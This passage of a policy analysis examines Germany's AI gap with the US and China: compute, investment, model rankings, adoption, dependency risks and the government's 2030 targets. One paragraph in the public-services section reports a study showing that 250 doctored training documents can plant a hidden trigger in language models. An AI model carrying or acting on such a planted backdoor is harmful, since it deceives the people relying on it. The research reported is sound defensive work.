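| Venture capital invested in AI, 2025 | EU investors: $13.1 billion | $119.8 billion | $16.3 billion | very wide, trend unclear |
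| Time behind the best US models | Mistral (France): about a year in May 2025 | in the lead | seven months on average since 2023 | widening for Europe |
| AI companies, February 2025 | Germany: 1,980 | 21,719 | 4,500 | probably steady |
| World rank in AI publications, 2024 | Germany: 5th | 2nd | 1st | roughly steady |
| Companies using AI, 2025 | Germany: 26.0% | not in the survey | not in the survey | unknown, but German use is rising fast |

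### Compute

Analysts usually measure compute in H100 equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia has sold since 2022. A data centre with 10,000 H100 equivalents can do about as much work as 10,000 of those chips.

In 2025, the large German data centres on public record had computing power equivalent to about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Roughly nine tenths of that was in the Jupiter supercomputer at the Jülich research centre. The true German total is higher, because the database behind these figures covers only 10% to 20% of the world's large data centres. EFI therefore advises readers to use the numbers to compare countries, not as exact totals.

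German companies can't freely use most of this capacity. Public bodies run it, and EU state-aid law lets firms use such machines only for early-stage work, before they compete in a market. A start-up could test a new training method on Jupiter, for example, but couldn't use the machine to answer paying customers' questions every day. In the United States, private companies build, finance and use most of the AI compute.

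Germany could build a machine four times the size of Jupiter and still fall further behind the United States in relative terms. In September 2025, when Fox and colleagues published their study, the biggest American system, Colossus in Memphis, had about 275,000 H100 equivalents, nearly twelve times as many as Jupiter. The European "gigafactory" that Germany hopes to host would have about 100,000, but its American counterpart, Colossus 2, was due to have 2.2 million, or 22 times as many.

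Planned data centres are less certain than finished ones, and some of these figures come from unofficial reports. The German list also includes some private projects. EFI mentions a Deutsche Telekom data centre with an estimated 20,000 H100 equivalents and one by Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, with up to 100,000 chips. Together they would multiply the German total. But Germany is also losing ground to countries other than the United States and China. France has a project for 1.3 million H100 equivalents by 2028, and South Korea has one for 5.1 million.

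Electricity is one reason German projects are smaller and slower. Power can make up about half of a data centre's running costs, and it is expensive in Germany by international standards. EFI also reports that a grid connection takes up to seven years on average, much longer than in other countries. An operator who applied at the time of the task force's warning could wait until late 2033.

China also has far less compute than the United States, with publicly recorded capacity about a sixth of the American level. But in EFI's comparison, the European countries, including Germany, are far below both.

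### Investment

The share of GDP that Germany spends on AI is less than half that of the United States and below the EU average, which was 0.75% in 2023. EFI takes these figures from OECD estimates and warns that AI spending is hard to measure. It says more clearly that the gap grew in 2025, as investment rose sharply in the United States and more slowly in Germany and the rest of the EU.

German spending is also more concentrated on research and development, which gets about 49% of the money, compared with 29% in the United States. The rest pays for data and equipment. Multiplying these shares by total spending gives the amounts below.

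| Share of GDP, 2023 | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | about 0.26% | about 0.35% |
| Data and equipment for AI | about 0.27% | about 0.87% |

Relative to the size of its economy, the United States spends about a third more than Germany on research and development and more than three times as much on data and equipment. This fits the task force's description of Germany as strong in research but slow to build and sell things.

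Public money is a small part of Germany's AI spending. The government eventually set aside about 5 billion euros up to 2025 for its 2018 national AI strategy, but by the end of 2024 it had used only 2.8 billion for specific projects. That is less than half a billion a year, or about 2% of what the whole country spent on AI in 2023. EFI also found no sound evaluation of what the funding achieved. It gives no comparable figures for American or Chinese public spending, so it is unclear whether the gap in public money is growing.

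### Do the US and China outspend the EU budget?

The task force compared American and Chinese computing investment with the EU's yearly budget. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie reports the comparison without figures, but the EU's 2026 budget, about 190 billion euros, allows a rough check.

The claim is almost certainly true for the United States. In 2023, the country spent about 220 billion euros on data and equipment for AI, which was 71% of its AI spending and already more than the EU budget. Not all of this went to computing infrastructure, but spending has risen steeply since. ATHENE, the cybersecurity research centre, puts total American investment in AI research, development and infrastructure at several hundred billion euros a year, most of it from companies.

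China alone may not spend more on data centres than the EU budget. ATHENE places it "somewhat behind" the United States but gives no figure. China has about a sixth of America's documented compute, so it probably spends much less on data centres. The Zentrum's wording most naturally refers to the two countries together, and on that reading the task force is right.

The comparison is still odd. Most of the American money is private, while the EU budget is public and pays largely for farming and for poorer regions. The budget is also small, at about 1% of the EU's economic output, because member states do most of their public spending themselves. Counting both public and private money, the EU spent about 130 billion euros on AI in 2023, against 310 billion in the United States. That gap is large, but much less hopeless than the budget comparison, which could easily suggest that the United States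 invests more in AI than Europe could afford.

The European Commission has since put the cost of catching up at 500 billion euros. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said after a summit in Dublin in November 2026 that the EU needed the money for things like more compute and its own top models, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The money is to come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget. Spread over the seven years of that budget, it would come to about 71 billion euros a year, roughly a third of what the United States spent on data and equipment in 2023.

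### Leading models

In September 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the ten highest scores in Epoch AI's *Models*, a public list. Germany produced nine notable models between 2023 and 2025 by EFI's count, compared with eleven from France and 24 from the whole EU. Most of the German models came from research institutions, often working with American partners, as the Technical University of Berlin did with Google. The three German companies on the list are DeepL, deepset and Bosch.

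Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient measure of the gap. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, so that models released years apart can be compared. A single benchmark can't distinguish between the best models once they get nearly everything right.

A point on the index means little by itself, and it corresponds to a different change in score on each test. Between February 2024 and May 2025, the French company Mistral raised its score on a set of hard competition maths problems from 24% to 82%, but the models that got those scores are only 13 points apart on the index.

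Mistral is also the best stand-in for Germany, which has no general-purpose model near the top. The table lists four Mistral models, with scores and ranks from Epoch AI's *Mistral Large*, *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)*, *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* and *Mistral Medium 3*.

| Mistral model | ECI score | Rank at release | A leading US model at the time | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, February 2024 | 120 | 3rd of 43 | 125 (OpenAI, January 2024) | 5 |
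| Large 2, July 2024 | 126 | 4th of 68 | 130 (Anthropic, June 2024) | 4 |
| Large 2, November 2024 | 129 | 11th of 93 | 137 (OpenAI, September 2024) | 8 |
| Medium 3, May 2025 | 133 | 25th of 115 | 147 (OpenAI, April 2025) | 14 |

Each Mistral release scored higher than the last, but Mistral fell in the ranking because the leaders improved faster. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A model that trails the best score by 14 points is therefore about a year behind.

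By late 2026 the best score was 173, 40 points above Medium 3. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of 2.9 years. This estimate is too pessimistic because Medium 3 was already a year and a half old and Mistral has released newer models, including Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

Mistral gained 13 points in a little over fourteen months, or about 11 a year. As a rough guess, it would have reached about 149 by November 2026 at that pace, leaving it 24 points, or 1.7 years, behind.

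Over the task force's window of 12 to 18 months, the leaders would gain another 14 to 21 points. If Mistral kept gaining 11 a year, its deficit would grow to about 28 points by May 2028, or two years of the leaders' progress. To halve its current deficit by then, it would have to match the leaders' 21 points and gain another 12. It would need to gain 22 points a year, twice its earlier pace.

These figures are much less precise than they look:

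- **The scores are uncertain.** In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI gave Medium 3 a score of 135 but considered anything from 125 to 136 plausible. Against OpenAI's best model of the time, that range means a deficit of anywhere from nine to nineteen months.
- **The leaders don't improve at a constant rate.** According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by 8 points on average, or four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months. If progress really has been that much faster in 2026, Mistral's estimated 24 points are only about one year.
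- **Medium 3 may not be a fair choice.** As the name suggests, it isn't Mistral's largest kind of model, and the leaders' scores come from their strongest ones.
- **A year behind doesn't mean a year to catch up.** A lab with little compute may need much longer than the leaders did. A lab that can copy published methods may need less time.

So the example supports the task force on the direction, at least up to May 2025, but "1.7 years" is not a reliable measurement. The example also describes a French company, and a German lab starting from nothing would be further behind.

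China is much closer to the United States. Since 2023 every model at the very front has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. However, HumanxAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, describes the performance gap between the two countries as effectively closed. The two findings may differ because they come from different tests. When both countries' models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores can hide a seven-month gap.

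Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leaders with roughly a sixth of the documented compute, which suggests that compute doesn't decide everything. Venture capital also explains little of the EU's gap with China, since Chinese investors put only slightly more into AI than European investors did in 2025. But these figures leave out what large technology companies spend from their own profits, and China has several such companies working on AI models.

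### Companies, research and people

Germany has more AI companies than any other EU country and ranks seventh in the world, behind Britain, Canada, China, India, Japan and the United States. The United States has eleven times as many AI companies as Germany and about four times as many people, so it has a little under three times as many companies per person.

EFI counted these companies in the business database Crunchbase in February 2025. It gives no earlier count, but the gap in numbers is probably steady, judging by the companies' ages. In Germany, 31.3% were less than five years old, compared with 32.9% in the United States. If Germany were founding AI companies much more slowly, its share of young ones should be clearly lower.

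The gap in funding is larger. AI companies in the EU received about $13.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, or around $1.4 million for each company in the database. American companies averaged about $6.3 million each. American investors provided nearly a third of the EU total.

EFI says two things make it harder for European start-ups to grow. A German company that wants to sell in Spain and Poland has to follow different national rules in each, whereas an American one has a single large market at home. Germany also taxes employee shares unfavourably. An engineer paid partly in company shares may owe tax on them when she changes jobs, even though she can't sell them yet. This makes it harder for young companies to attract good people by offering shares instead of high salaries.

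The task force's phrase "strong starting position" is a fair description of German research. German researchers published 14,415 AI papers in 2024, the most in the EU, and the EU as a whole published clearly more than the United States. They also work on current topics. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was the subject of 13.4% of German AI papers, compared with 16.9% of American and 8.7% of Chinese ones, although China published the most papers on it.

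Paper counts don't measure quality, however, and companies don't publish some of their most valuable research. Germany's lead over its neighbours also matters less closer to the market. From 2020 to 2022, German inventors filed 1,709 international AI patent applications, again the most in the EU but well behind the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. American and Chinese applications had risen steeply since 2016 and everyone else's more slowly, so the patent gap was widening. EFI describes Germany and the EU as capable in research, middling in patents and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

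There is less evidence about talent. EFI lists skilled staff among the things that every part of AI development depends on, but its country comparisons cover only papers, patents, models, companies and money. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie cites the density of talent in the United States and China as a reason to doubt that Europe can soon match their models, but gives no figure. To find out whether the gap is growing, the government would need to count how many AI researchers move to Germany each year, how many leave, and where the best ones go.

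### Why a country can use AI well without building it

The EU countries that build the most AI models are not the ones whose companies use AI most. Denmark leads in use, with 42.0% of companies using AI, followed by Finland and Sweden, but none of the three is among the ten countries with the most notable models. France has produced the most notable models in the EU but isn't among the EU's top ten in use.

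Building a frontier model takes a huge amount of money, chips and expertise in one place before any customer pays, but using one takes only an internet connection and a subscription. A bakery chain in Saxony can plan its deliveries with an American model for a few hundred euros a month, whether the nearest frontier lab is in Leipzig or San Francisco. If it doesn't want to send its data abroad, it can download an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to run. The bakery gives up little in quality, because open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

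European law also burdens those who build AI models more than those who use them. American companies typically train their models on public data from the internet. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts that, and lawyers disagree about what it allows. EFI describes German research models that came out months late because of legal concerns, and only under a licence that ruled out commercial use. EFI calls it almost absurd that American companies sell Europeans models whose training didn't follow those rules.

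The share of German companies with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 11.6% in 2023 to 26.0% in 2025, putting Germany eighth in the EU. Germany is ahead of the EU average in every company size group, and its lead is greatest among small firms.

| Company size | Germany, 2025 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 employees | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| 50 to 249 employees | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| 250 or more employees | 57.0% | 55.0% |

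These figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and don't cover the United States or China, so they can't show whether Germany is catching up with either. Eurostat also counts a company where one clerk asks a chatbot to tidy up emails the same as one where AI agents order parts and reschedule production. If American firms are moving to the second kind of use faster, Germany could be falling behind in use even as its percentage rises.

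Germany's best chance of doing better than average is in industry, because of the data its manufacturers hold, but that data is scattered. A model that predicts when a machine tool will fail needs records of many machines failing, and a single manufacturer rarely has enough. Companies would have to pool their records, but most are reluctant because they fear giving away business secrets. In an April 2025 Bitkom survey that EFI cites, only 9% of companies used data spaces, the shared systems meant for this purpose, although another 40% were considering it.

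## What does Germany risk if it falls further behind?

The government warns of dependence. The task force fears that the gap will keep growing until Germany has to live with other people's decisions. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie sums up this argument as "Fremdbestimmung", which means having someone else run your affairs.

At the summit, Merz went further and called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*). In the speech where he described a huge shift of power and resources, he also asked who will in future be able to shape the technological foundations of their own freedom, according to the Zentrum. In her foreword for the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, Reiche presents the matter as a choice between watching others set the standards and helping to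 write the rules.

These warnings are about power and don't explain how a hospital, a car maker or a taxpayer would be worse off. *Cybernation Deutschland*, written a year earlier by a group of German AI and security researchers (Binnig, Peters et al., 2025), comes closer. It argues that foreign suppliers could dictate prices, restrict access or change the interfaces that connect a model to a customer's software. The researchers work at centres that could benefit from the national AI programme they propose, and they give no examples of a supplier treating Germany this way, but some of what they describe has happened since.

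### Losing access to models and chips

The clearest case is the American export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

A hospital in Kassel, for example, might use such a model to draft discharge letters. When the order took effect, the supplier would block the hospital's requests and the doctors would have to write the letters themselves. This would be a nuisance if the hospital had started using the model a month earlier, but a serious problem if it had already let its typists go and built its bed planning on the same model. The damage from a cut-off grows with use, which the task force wants to increase quickly.

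Even after the June controls, the government went on counting on top American models as what Leisegang calls a bridging solution.

AI companies also restrict access for their own reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations, most of them American. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

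The November pause is weaker evidence for the government's case than the export controls. The pause applies to American customers too, and nobody loses a model they already have. A German lab with an equally dangerous model ought to hold it back as well, so having a lab in Germany would not solve the problem. But the pause does give the developer an advantage. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable, while outside customers could wait much longer.

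Germany's access to advanced AI chips can depend on US policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into groups for buying these chips. Germany was one of 18 partners that could buy almost without limit, while Austria, Poland and Switzerland faced caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Germany would have lost little under the rule, but only because Washington had put it in the favored group.

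A dispute over much simpler chips did hurt German industry. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Within weeks, the shortage of these inexpensive parts had led German car makers to warn of production stops and Bosch to cut working hours at its plant in Salzgitter. Nobody in Germany had started the dispute, and the country's skill at making cars did not protect it from the shortage.

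### Paying more, on worse terms

So far, AI prices have mostly fallen. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged developers $30 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In August 2025, it charged $1.25 for GPT-5. A German company that depended on OpenAI throughout that period ended up with a much better model at a twenty-fourth of the input price.

The risk is that suppliers could raise prices once customers can't easily leave. Suppose a town hall pays an American supplier 200,000 euros a year, and moving to an equally good rival at the same price would cost 300,000 euros in tests, retraining and new software. Over a three-year contract, the supplier could charge up to 100,000 euros a year more, a 50% increase, before moving became cheaper, even if it improved nothing.

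Something similar has happened with older software. Many data centres use VMware's programs to run several systems on one machine. After the American chip company Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, it stopped selling permanent licences for these programs and moved customers to subscriptions. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, complained of steep price rises and challenged the takeover's approval in the EU's General Court in July 2025. CISPE's members are the aggrieved customers, so they have reason to stress the damage, but they face the same difficulty in leaving as the town hall.

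Suppliers can also change the product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed older models from ChatGPT, but it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days because so many people complained. Developers who had built GPT-4o into their own programs kept their access. German companies already face unannounced product changes, though these have been fairly minor so far. A sudden and damaging rise in AI prices is still hypothetical.

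### Profits and know-how

The Zentrum accepts the government's concern that relying on a few American suppliers could drain a lot of value and intellectual capital from the country. German economic output is about 4.5 trillion euros a year, so the government's 10% target for AI comes to about 450 billion. Nobody knows what share of this would go to foreign companies for models and computing, but if it were 5%, Germany would pay them about 22.5 billion euros a year, roughly what the whole country spent on AI in 2023.

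A German company that pays 50,000 euros for a foreign model and saves 200,000 euros by using it is still better off. But Germany misses out on the supplier's gains, including much of the tax on its profits, the well-paid jobs and the money for developing the next model. Those gains can help the supplier's home country move further ahead, which is one way to understand the shift of resources that Merz described.

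Markus Beckedahl, who founded netzpolitik.org, thinks the government itself is partly encouraging dependence on foreign companies. In *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, written after an investment summit in October, Beckedahl (2026) complained that Nvidia was getting 300 million for graphics cards while investing in German start-ups and tying them to its own products. He also pointed out that the 16 billion euros Amazon promised to invest next year is close to what it already spends in Germany each year. His post is short and angry, and he leaves out that much of such spending pays German builders and staff. But he is right that a large investment by a foreign company can increase dependence on that company.

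A loss of know-how is harder to trace than a loss of money. Binnig and colleagues warn that whoever runs the infrastructure can siphon off customers' data. A pump maker that sends ten years of repair records to an American model is handing over much of what it knows about why pumps fail. The large American suppliers say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, and there is no well-documented case of a German manufacturer losing its secrets this way. Leisegang warns that the looser EU data protection rules the German government wants would help the dominant American and Chinese companies most.

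### Public services and defence

A town hall that uses a foreign model to assess benefit claims may not be able to tell why the model recommends refusing one. Binnig and colleagues fear that models from another legal culture could distort such decisions, or that medical systems trained on data from a different population could misdiagnose German patients. They also think a hostile state could use popular models to deepen social divisions or undermine trust in institutions.

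There is some evidence that AI models' answers can reflect political views. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Because the US government competes with China, a German authority would want to repeat the test and also test American models with questions about American politics.

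Hidden manipulation is a more serious possibility. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a secret trigger in language models of every size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that a government planted anything worse in a model that German authorities use.

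Ordinary software is easier to inspect than an AI model. Police in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia search their data with software from the American company Palantir. Before Bavaria introduced its version, it had a Fraunhofer institute examine the source code, and the institute found no back door. Nobody can read a large AI model line by line like that, not even its developers. If the model were built in Germany, authorities could check the training data and decide on updates, but they still couldn't fully verify how it would behave.

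The closest precedent in defence is from March 2025, when the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. It restored access within days. The United States has done nothing similar to the German armed forces with AI, but an army that plans operations with an American model has to consider that Washington could switch it off during a disagreement, when the army might need it.

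### Cyberattacks

Wildberger worries most about cyberattacks, according to dasTECHNO's summary of a Handelsblatt report. Attackers can use AI to search programs for flaws and write the code to exploit them, leaving defenders less time to install a fix. Grollmann's *Tech-Allianz warnt vor neuer Welle von Cyberangriffen* reports that OpenAI and 127 other signatories of an open letter expect AI-assisted attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated in the coming months.

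Germany would face these attacks even if it led the world in AI, but falling behind makes them worse if German defenders get good tools later than the attackers do. ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI für Cybersicherheit einsetzen* (2026) reported a week before the summit that Wildberger considers AI the most effective protection. Because Mythos Preview had a limited release, a company with early access could find and repair holes in its systems before criminals had a comparable model, while a German waterworks without it depended on its software suppliers having access.

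### Losing ground in industry

Even with full access to foreign AI, German companies could also lose customers to rivals that use AI better. Binnig and colleagues give the example of industrial robotics, where they consider Germany a world leader but think it could lose that position for lack of AI skills.

Suppose a furniture factory in Poland is choosing between two equally strong and precise robot arms. A technician needs two days to program the German arm for each new chair design, while the Chinese arm learns by watching a worker for an hour. The factory buys the Chinese arm, and the manufacturer may get data from every chair the arm assembles, which it can use to improve the next model. After a few years, the German company would be behind on data as well as on AI.

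German robot makers have already lost ground, but AI probably isn't the main reason. China buys more than half of the world's new robots. The International Federation of Robotics found that Chinese suppliers sold 57% of the industrial robots installed there in 2024, up from about 28% a decade earlier. Lower prices and state support explain much of that rise, and most of it came before robots could learn tasks by watching. Kuka, the best-known German manufacturer, has belonged to the Chinese group Midea since 2017.

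A German robot maker can also buy or download the AI it needs, so the main industrial risk is adopting AI too slowly. That would change if foreign suppliers kept their best robotics models for themselves or for the German company's competitors.

### How much power would others really have?

A supplier that cut off Germany would lose one of its largest foreign markets and alarm its customers elsewhere. Several American companies also sell strong models, so a German customer can switch if its supplier raises prices, provided it has kept that option open. Competition offers much less protection against governments, because a single order from Washington could cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the highest-scoring models.

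Open-weight models are the best protection against being cut off. Once the Kassel hospital runs one on its own machines, no foreign company can disable it remotely. The model would be a few months behind the best ones, and the chips needed to run it come mainly from American companies.

New versions of open-weight models aren't guaranteed either. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred companies based in the EU from using the model directly, although they could use other companies' products that contained it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Chinese models would probably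 remain available to download, but Beijing could tighten the rules later.

Europe has some power over chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and it depends on the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf for crucial mirrors and lasers. Without these machines, Nvidia's suppliers could not expand production for long. Washington has to take this into account before it restricts Europe's access to chips or AI models.

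But this power is slow and awkward to use. If Europe stopped deliveries, factories could keep making chips for some time with the machines they have, whereas an American company can block a German customer's account in minutes. Stopping deliveries would also hurt the factories that make Europe's own chips. And ASML's machines contain important American parts, including light sources built in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate. Europe's position in the supply chain is probably more useful for deterring a long, deliberate embargo than for ending a sudden cut-off.

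Independence in AI would also be expensive. Binnig and colleagues estimate that a gigafactory costs 3 to 5 billion euros and training one large model costs between 30 million and several hundred million. If the chips last five years, a 4-billion-euro gigafactory costs 800 million euros a year before electricity. That would cover a year of AI subscriptions for about 2.7 million workers at 25 euros a month each.

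They reply that Germany will have to spend the money anyway, either on its own infrastructure or on American or Chinese suppliers. This is only partly convincing, because a foreign supplier spreads the cost of a model over customers around the world, while a German one might have to recover it from far fewer. If the German model is worse, many companies will pay for the foreign one as well. Part of the extra cost is better understood as insurance, which a model can provide without being the best if it is good enough to keep hospitals and authorities running. The task force's plans include such a European fallback.

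### Which risks depend on the next 18 months?

Most of these risks already exist, and Germany can't remove them by May 2028. Binnig and colleagues expect the infrastructure they propose to take three to five years to build. If Germany had started on the day of the warning, it would finish between November 2029 and November 2031. They also put the development cycle for models at 12 to 18 months, the same length as the window, so a new German lab could develop about one generation of models in that time.

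Decisions made within the window can still change how much damage a cut-off or a price rise would do later.

| Risk | If Germany does nothing before May 2028 | What decisions in the window could change |
|---|---|---|
| A government or supplier restricts a model | The risk remains, and more users depend on the model | Whether users have a tested replacement |
| Another country limits chip exports | The risk remains | How many chips Germany has installed or ordered |
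| Suppliers raise prices or change terms | Customers find it harder to leave each year | Contracts and software that allow switching |
| Profits and know-how go abroad | More money leaves as use grows | Little by 2028, more in the 2030s |
| Authorities rely on systems they can't inspect | The number of such systems grows | What authorities demand before they buy |
| Criminals attack with AI | Attacks increase in any case | How quickly defenders find and fix flaws |
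| German industry loses to rivals with better AI | Losses build up gradually | How soon manufacturers share data and adopt AI |

Contracts are the most urgent item in the table. A federal authority that signs a five-year contract in 2027 without a right to leave early is tied to its supplier until 2032, even if a good European model comes out in 2029. Avoiding this takes a few contract clauses and a test of the replacement, and the government could require both well before the first data centre in its plans opens.

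## What does the government plan to do in that time, and is it enough?

The task force's plan contains 18 key measures. Many were under way before the summit, and the report commits no money to any of them. Germany will probably reach the targets for using AI, perhaps even without the plan. The goals for building AI are harder to reach because they depend on contracts, permits and budgets that the ministries don't yet have.

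### The 18 measures

The report covers six areas: society, security, applications, infrastructure, frontier AI and talent. Menzel thinks it mainly emphasizes getting the technology into wide use. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie sees a clear focus on industry, and says the report is officially framed around society but its measures hardly address it.

For infrastructure, the ministries list the government's data centre strategy, the planned European gigafactories and a wider choice of suppliers in chip production. For applications, they list shared data spaces and the Plattform Industrie 4.0, a long-running government and industry network for connected factories. The security plans include a new AI institute and the EU's cybersecurity laws. To attract talent, the government wants to simplify immigration for skilled workers. The frontier AI plans consist of partnerships with other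 countries and a four-part approach to models. Some of the funding is to come through IPCEIs, large cross-border projects that EU governments may subsidise under special rules.

The table shows how far the main projects in these areas have come. Some, such as the AI cloud and the Nvidia deal, began separately and may not be among the 18 measures.

| Project | Lead | Money | Legal form and stage |
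|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre strategy | Digital ministry | No total reported | Government strategy, March 2026 |
| AI cloud for federal authorities | Digital ministry | Up to €250 million | Contract awarded in May 2026 |
| Nvidia chips for Germany | Federal government | Reportedly hundreds of millions | Cooperation announced on 19 October 2026 |
| AI security institute | Several ministries | No budget of its own reported | Council decision in June 2026, since established |
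| AI for public authorities with Mistral and SAP | Digital ministry | None committed | Letter of intent, November 2025 |
| Stake in the AI company Cohere | Federal government | €1 | Shareholding with special rights |

### The targets for 2030

Grams IT counted 46 indicators in the report, some without a target value. The table compares the main targets with the latest figures.

| Target for 2030 | Latest figure | Pace needed from 2025 |
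|---|---|---|
| 80% of large companies use AI | 57.0% in 2025 | 4.6 points a year |
| 55% of small and medium-sized companies use AI | about 25% in 2025 | 6 points a year |
| Three times as many AI start-ups | 935 in 2025, by one count | 25% a year |
| At least 10% of economic output based on AI | no agreed measure | depends on the definition |
| 90% of federal authorities use at least one AI application productively | not reported | unknown |
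| 80% of people use AI in everyday life | about a third in the EU used generative AI in 2025 | about 9 points a year |
| Four times the AI data centre capacity of 2025 | about 26,000 H100 equivalents on record in 2025 | 32% a year |
| Germany has a part in at least three European frontier AI labs | not reported | unknown |

The company targets are modest. The share of German companies using AI rose by 14.4 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, or about seven a year. At that rate, it would reach 62% by 2030. Small and medium-sized companies make up nearly all of the total, so their adoption could slow a little and still reach 55%.

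The government's AI roadmap already sets a tougher target. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, the goal is for about half of manufacturers to use AI in their core processes by 2030. A pump maker whose secretary writes letters with a chatbot counts towards the task force's 55%, but to count towards the roadmap's target, it would have to use AI for something like designing or testing pumps.

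The target for federal authorities has a similar weakness. It requires only one AI application per authority, so an agency with 3,000 employees could meet it if a single office used AI to sort incoming forms.

### Three times as many start-ups, or four?

The May 2026 roadmap from the research ministry (BMFTR) still aimed for four times as many AI start-ups as in 2025, which it listed as a milestone for the economy. The government doesn't appear to have explained the change, but there are at least three possible reasons.

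The ministries may have lowered their ambition, or they may have changed the starting year. The appliedAI Institute, a non-profit in Munich, counted 935 German AI start-ups in 2025, 36% more than the year before. (EFI's figure of 1,980 AI companies is higher because it includes older firms.) Four times 935 is 3,740. If the number grew by another 36% in 2026, it would be about 1,270, and three times that is about 3,800, so the two targets would be almost the same.

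It could also be a misunderstanding about percentages. The task force wants AI data centre capacity to grow "by 300%", which means quadrupling. If it used the same phrase for start-ups, someone summarising the report could easily have written "three times as many".

Even the higher target isn't extraordinary, since it requires growth of 32% a year, a little less than appliedAI found in 2025. But the number of start-ups doesn't measure their quality, so ten companies that resell an American chatbot would raise it more than one company that trains a successful model.

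### What is "AI-based" output?

The most ambitious-sounding target, from the Hightech Agenda, is for AI to account for at least a tenth of the economy. Whether Germany can reach it depends almost entirely on how the government measures that share.

Economists measure a company's output as value added, which is its sales minus what it pays for materials and outside services. Suppose a pump maker's value added is 10 million euros, which is 200,000 euros more than it would be without AI, and its employees use AI for 5% of their working hours. Its "AI-based" output could be any of the following.

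| What counts as AI-based | The pump maker's contribution |
|---|---|
| Output of companies that sell AI | €0 |
| All output of companies that use AI | €10 million |
| Output in proportion to the hours worked with AI | €500,000 |
| Extra output that exists only because of AI | €200,000 |

If only AI companies count, Germany can't reach the 10% target. A tenth of the economy is about 450 billion euros, so the 1,980 companies in EFI's count would need to average 227 million euros in value added. If all the output of companies that use AI counts, Germany has almost certainly passed 10% already, because more than half of its large companies use AI.

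The target would also be extremely hard to meet if it counted only the extra output that AI creates, because the economy would have to be about a ninth larger than it would be without AI. If AI's effect is close to zero now, it would have to add about 2.7% to output every year for four years, several times Germany's recent productivity growth. The ministries probably don't mean this, since a leaflet on the roadmap lists the 10% target and higher labour productivity as separate aims (BMFTR, 2026).

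Hours worked would be the most sensible basis. The government could survey employees every year, and the answer would be neither trivial nor impossible. In surveys of American workers, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that people used generative AI for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. This method leaves out machines that use AI without a person operating them, such as robots that weld car doors, so their use would have to be measured separately.

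### Data centres

In March 2026, the government adopted a data centre strategy with 28 measures. Its two main goals for 2030 are to at least double Germany's total data centre capacity and quadruple its capacity for AI and high-performance computing (very large calculations such as climate simulations).

Together, the two goals would shift German data centres strongly towards AI. If AI and high-performance computing now take up 20 of every 100 units of capacity, they would take up 80 of 200 by 2030. That is 60 of the 100 new units, leaving 40 for everything else, from online shops to company email.

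How much Germany gains depends on whether the government is counting data centre capacity or computing power. Grams writes of capacity, which operators usually measure in megawatts of electrical power, while dasTECHNO writes of computing power. The difference matters because new chips do more work with the same electricity. If chips become twice as efficient by 2030, four times the megawatts would give Germany eight times the computing power, while four times the computing power would need only twice the megawatts.

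Private companies may build much of the new capacity anyway. Four times the German capacity on public record in 2025 would be about 104,000 H100 equivalents, and the data centres planned by Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits could add up to 120,000. But the public record leaves out many data centres, so actual capacity in 2025 was higher and the two projects would cover less of the goal. Even 104,000 would be less than a twentieth of what was planned for Colossus 2, a single American site.

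The federal government doesn't control all the steps. Local and state authorities handle most building permits, and Grams found that the report expressly doesn't bind the states or municipalities, although the targets can't be met without their help. The goal of two and a half years from application to operation therefore depends on authorities that haven't agreed to it, and the summit won't add planners in districts that are short of them.

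### The state as a customer

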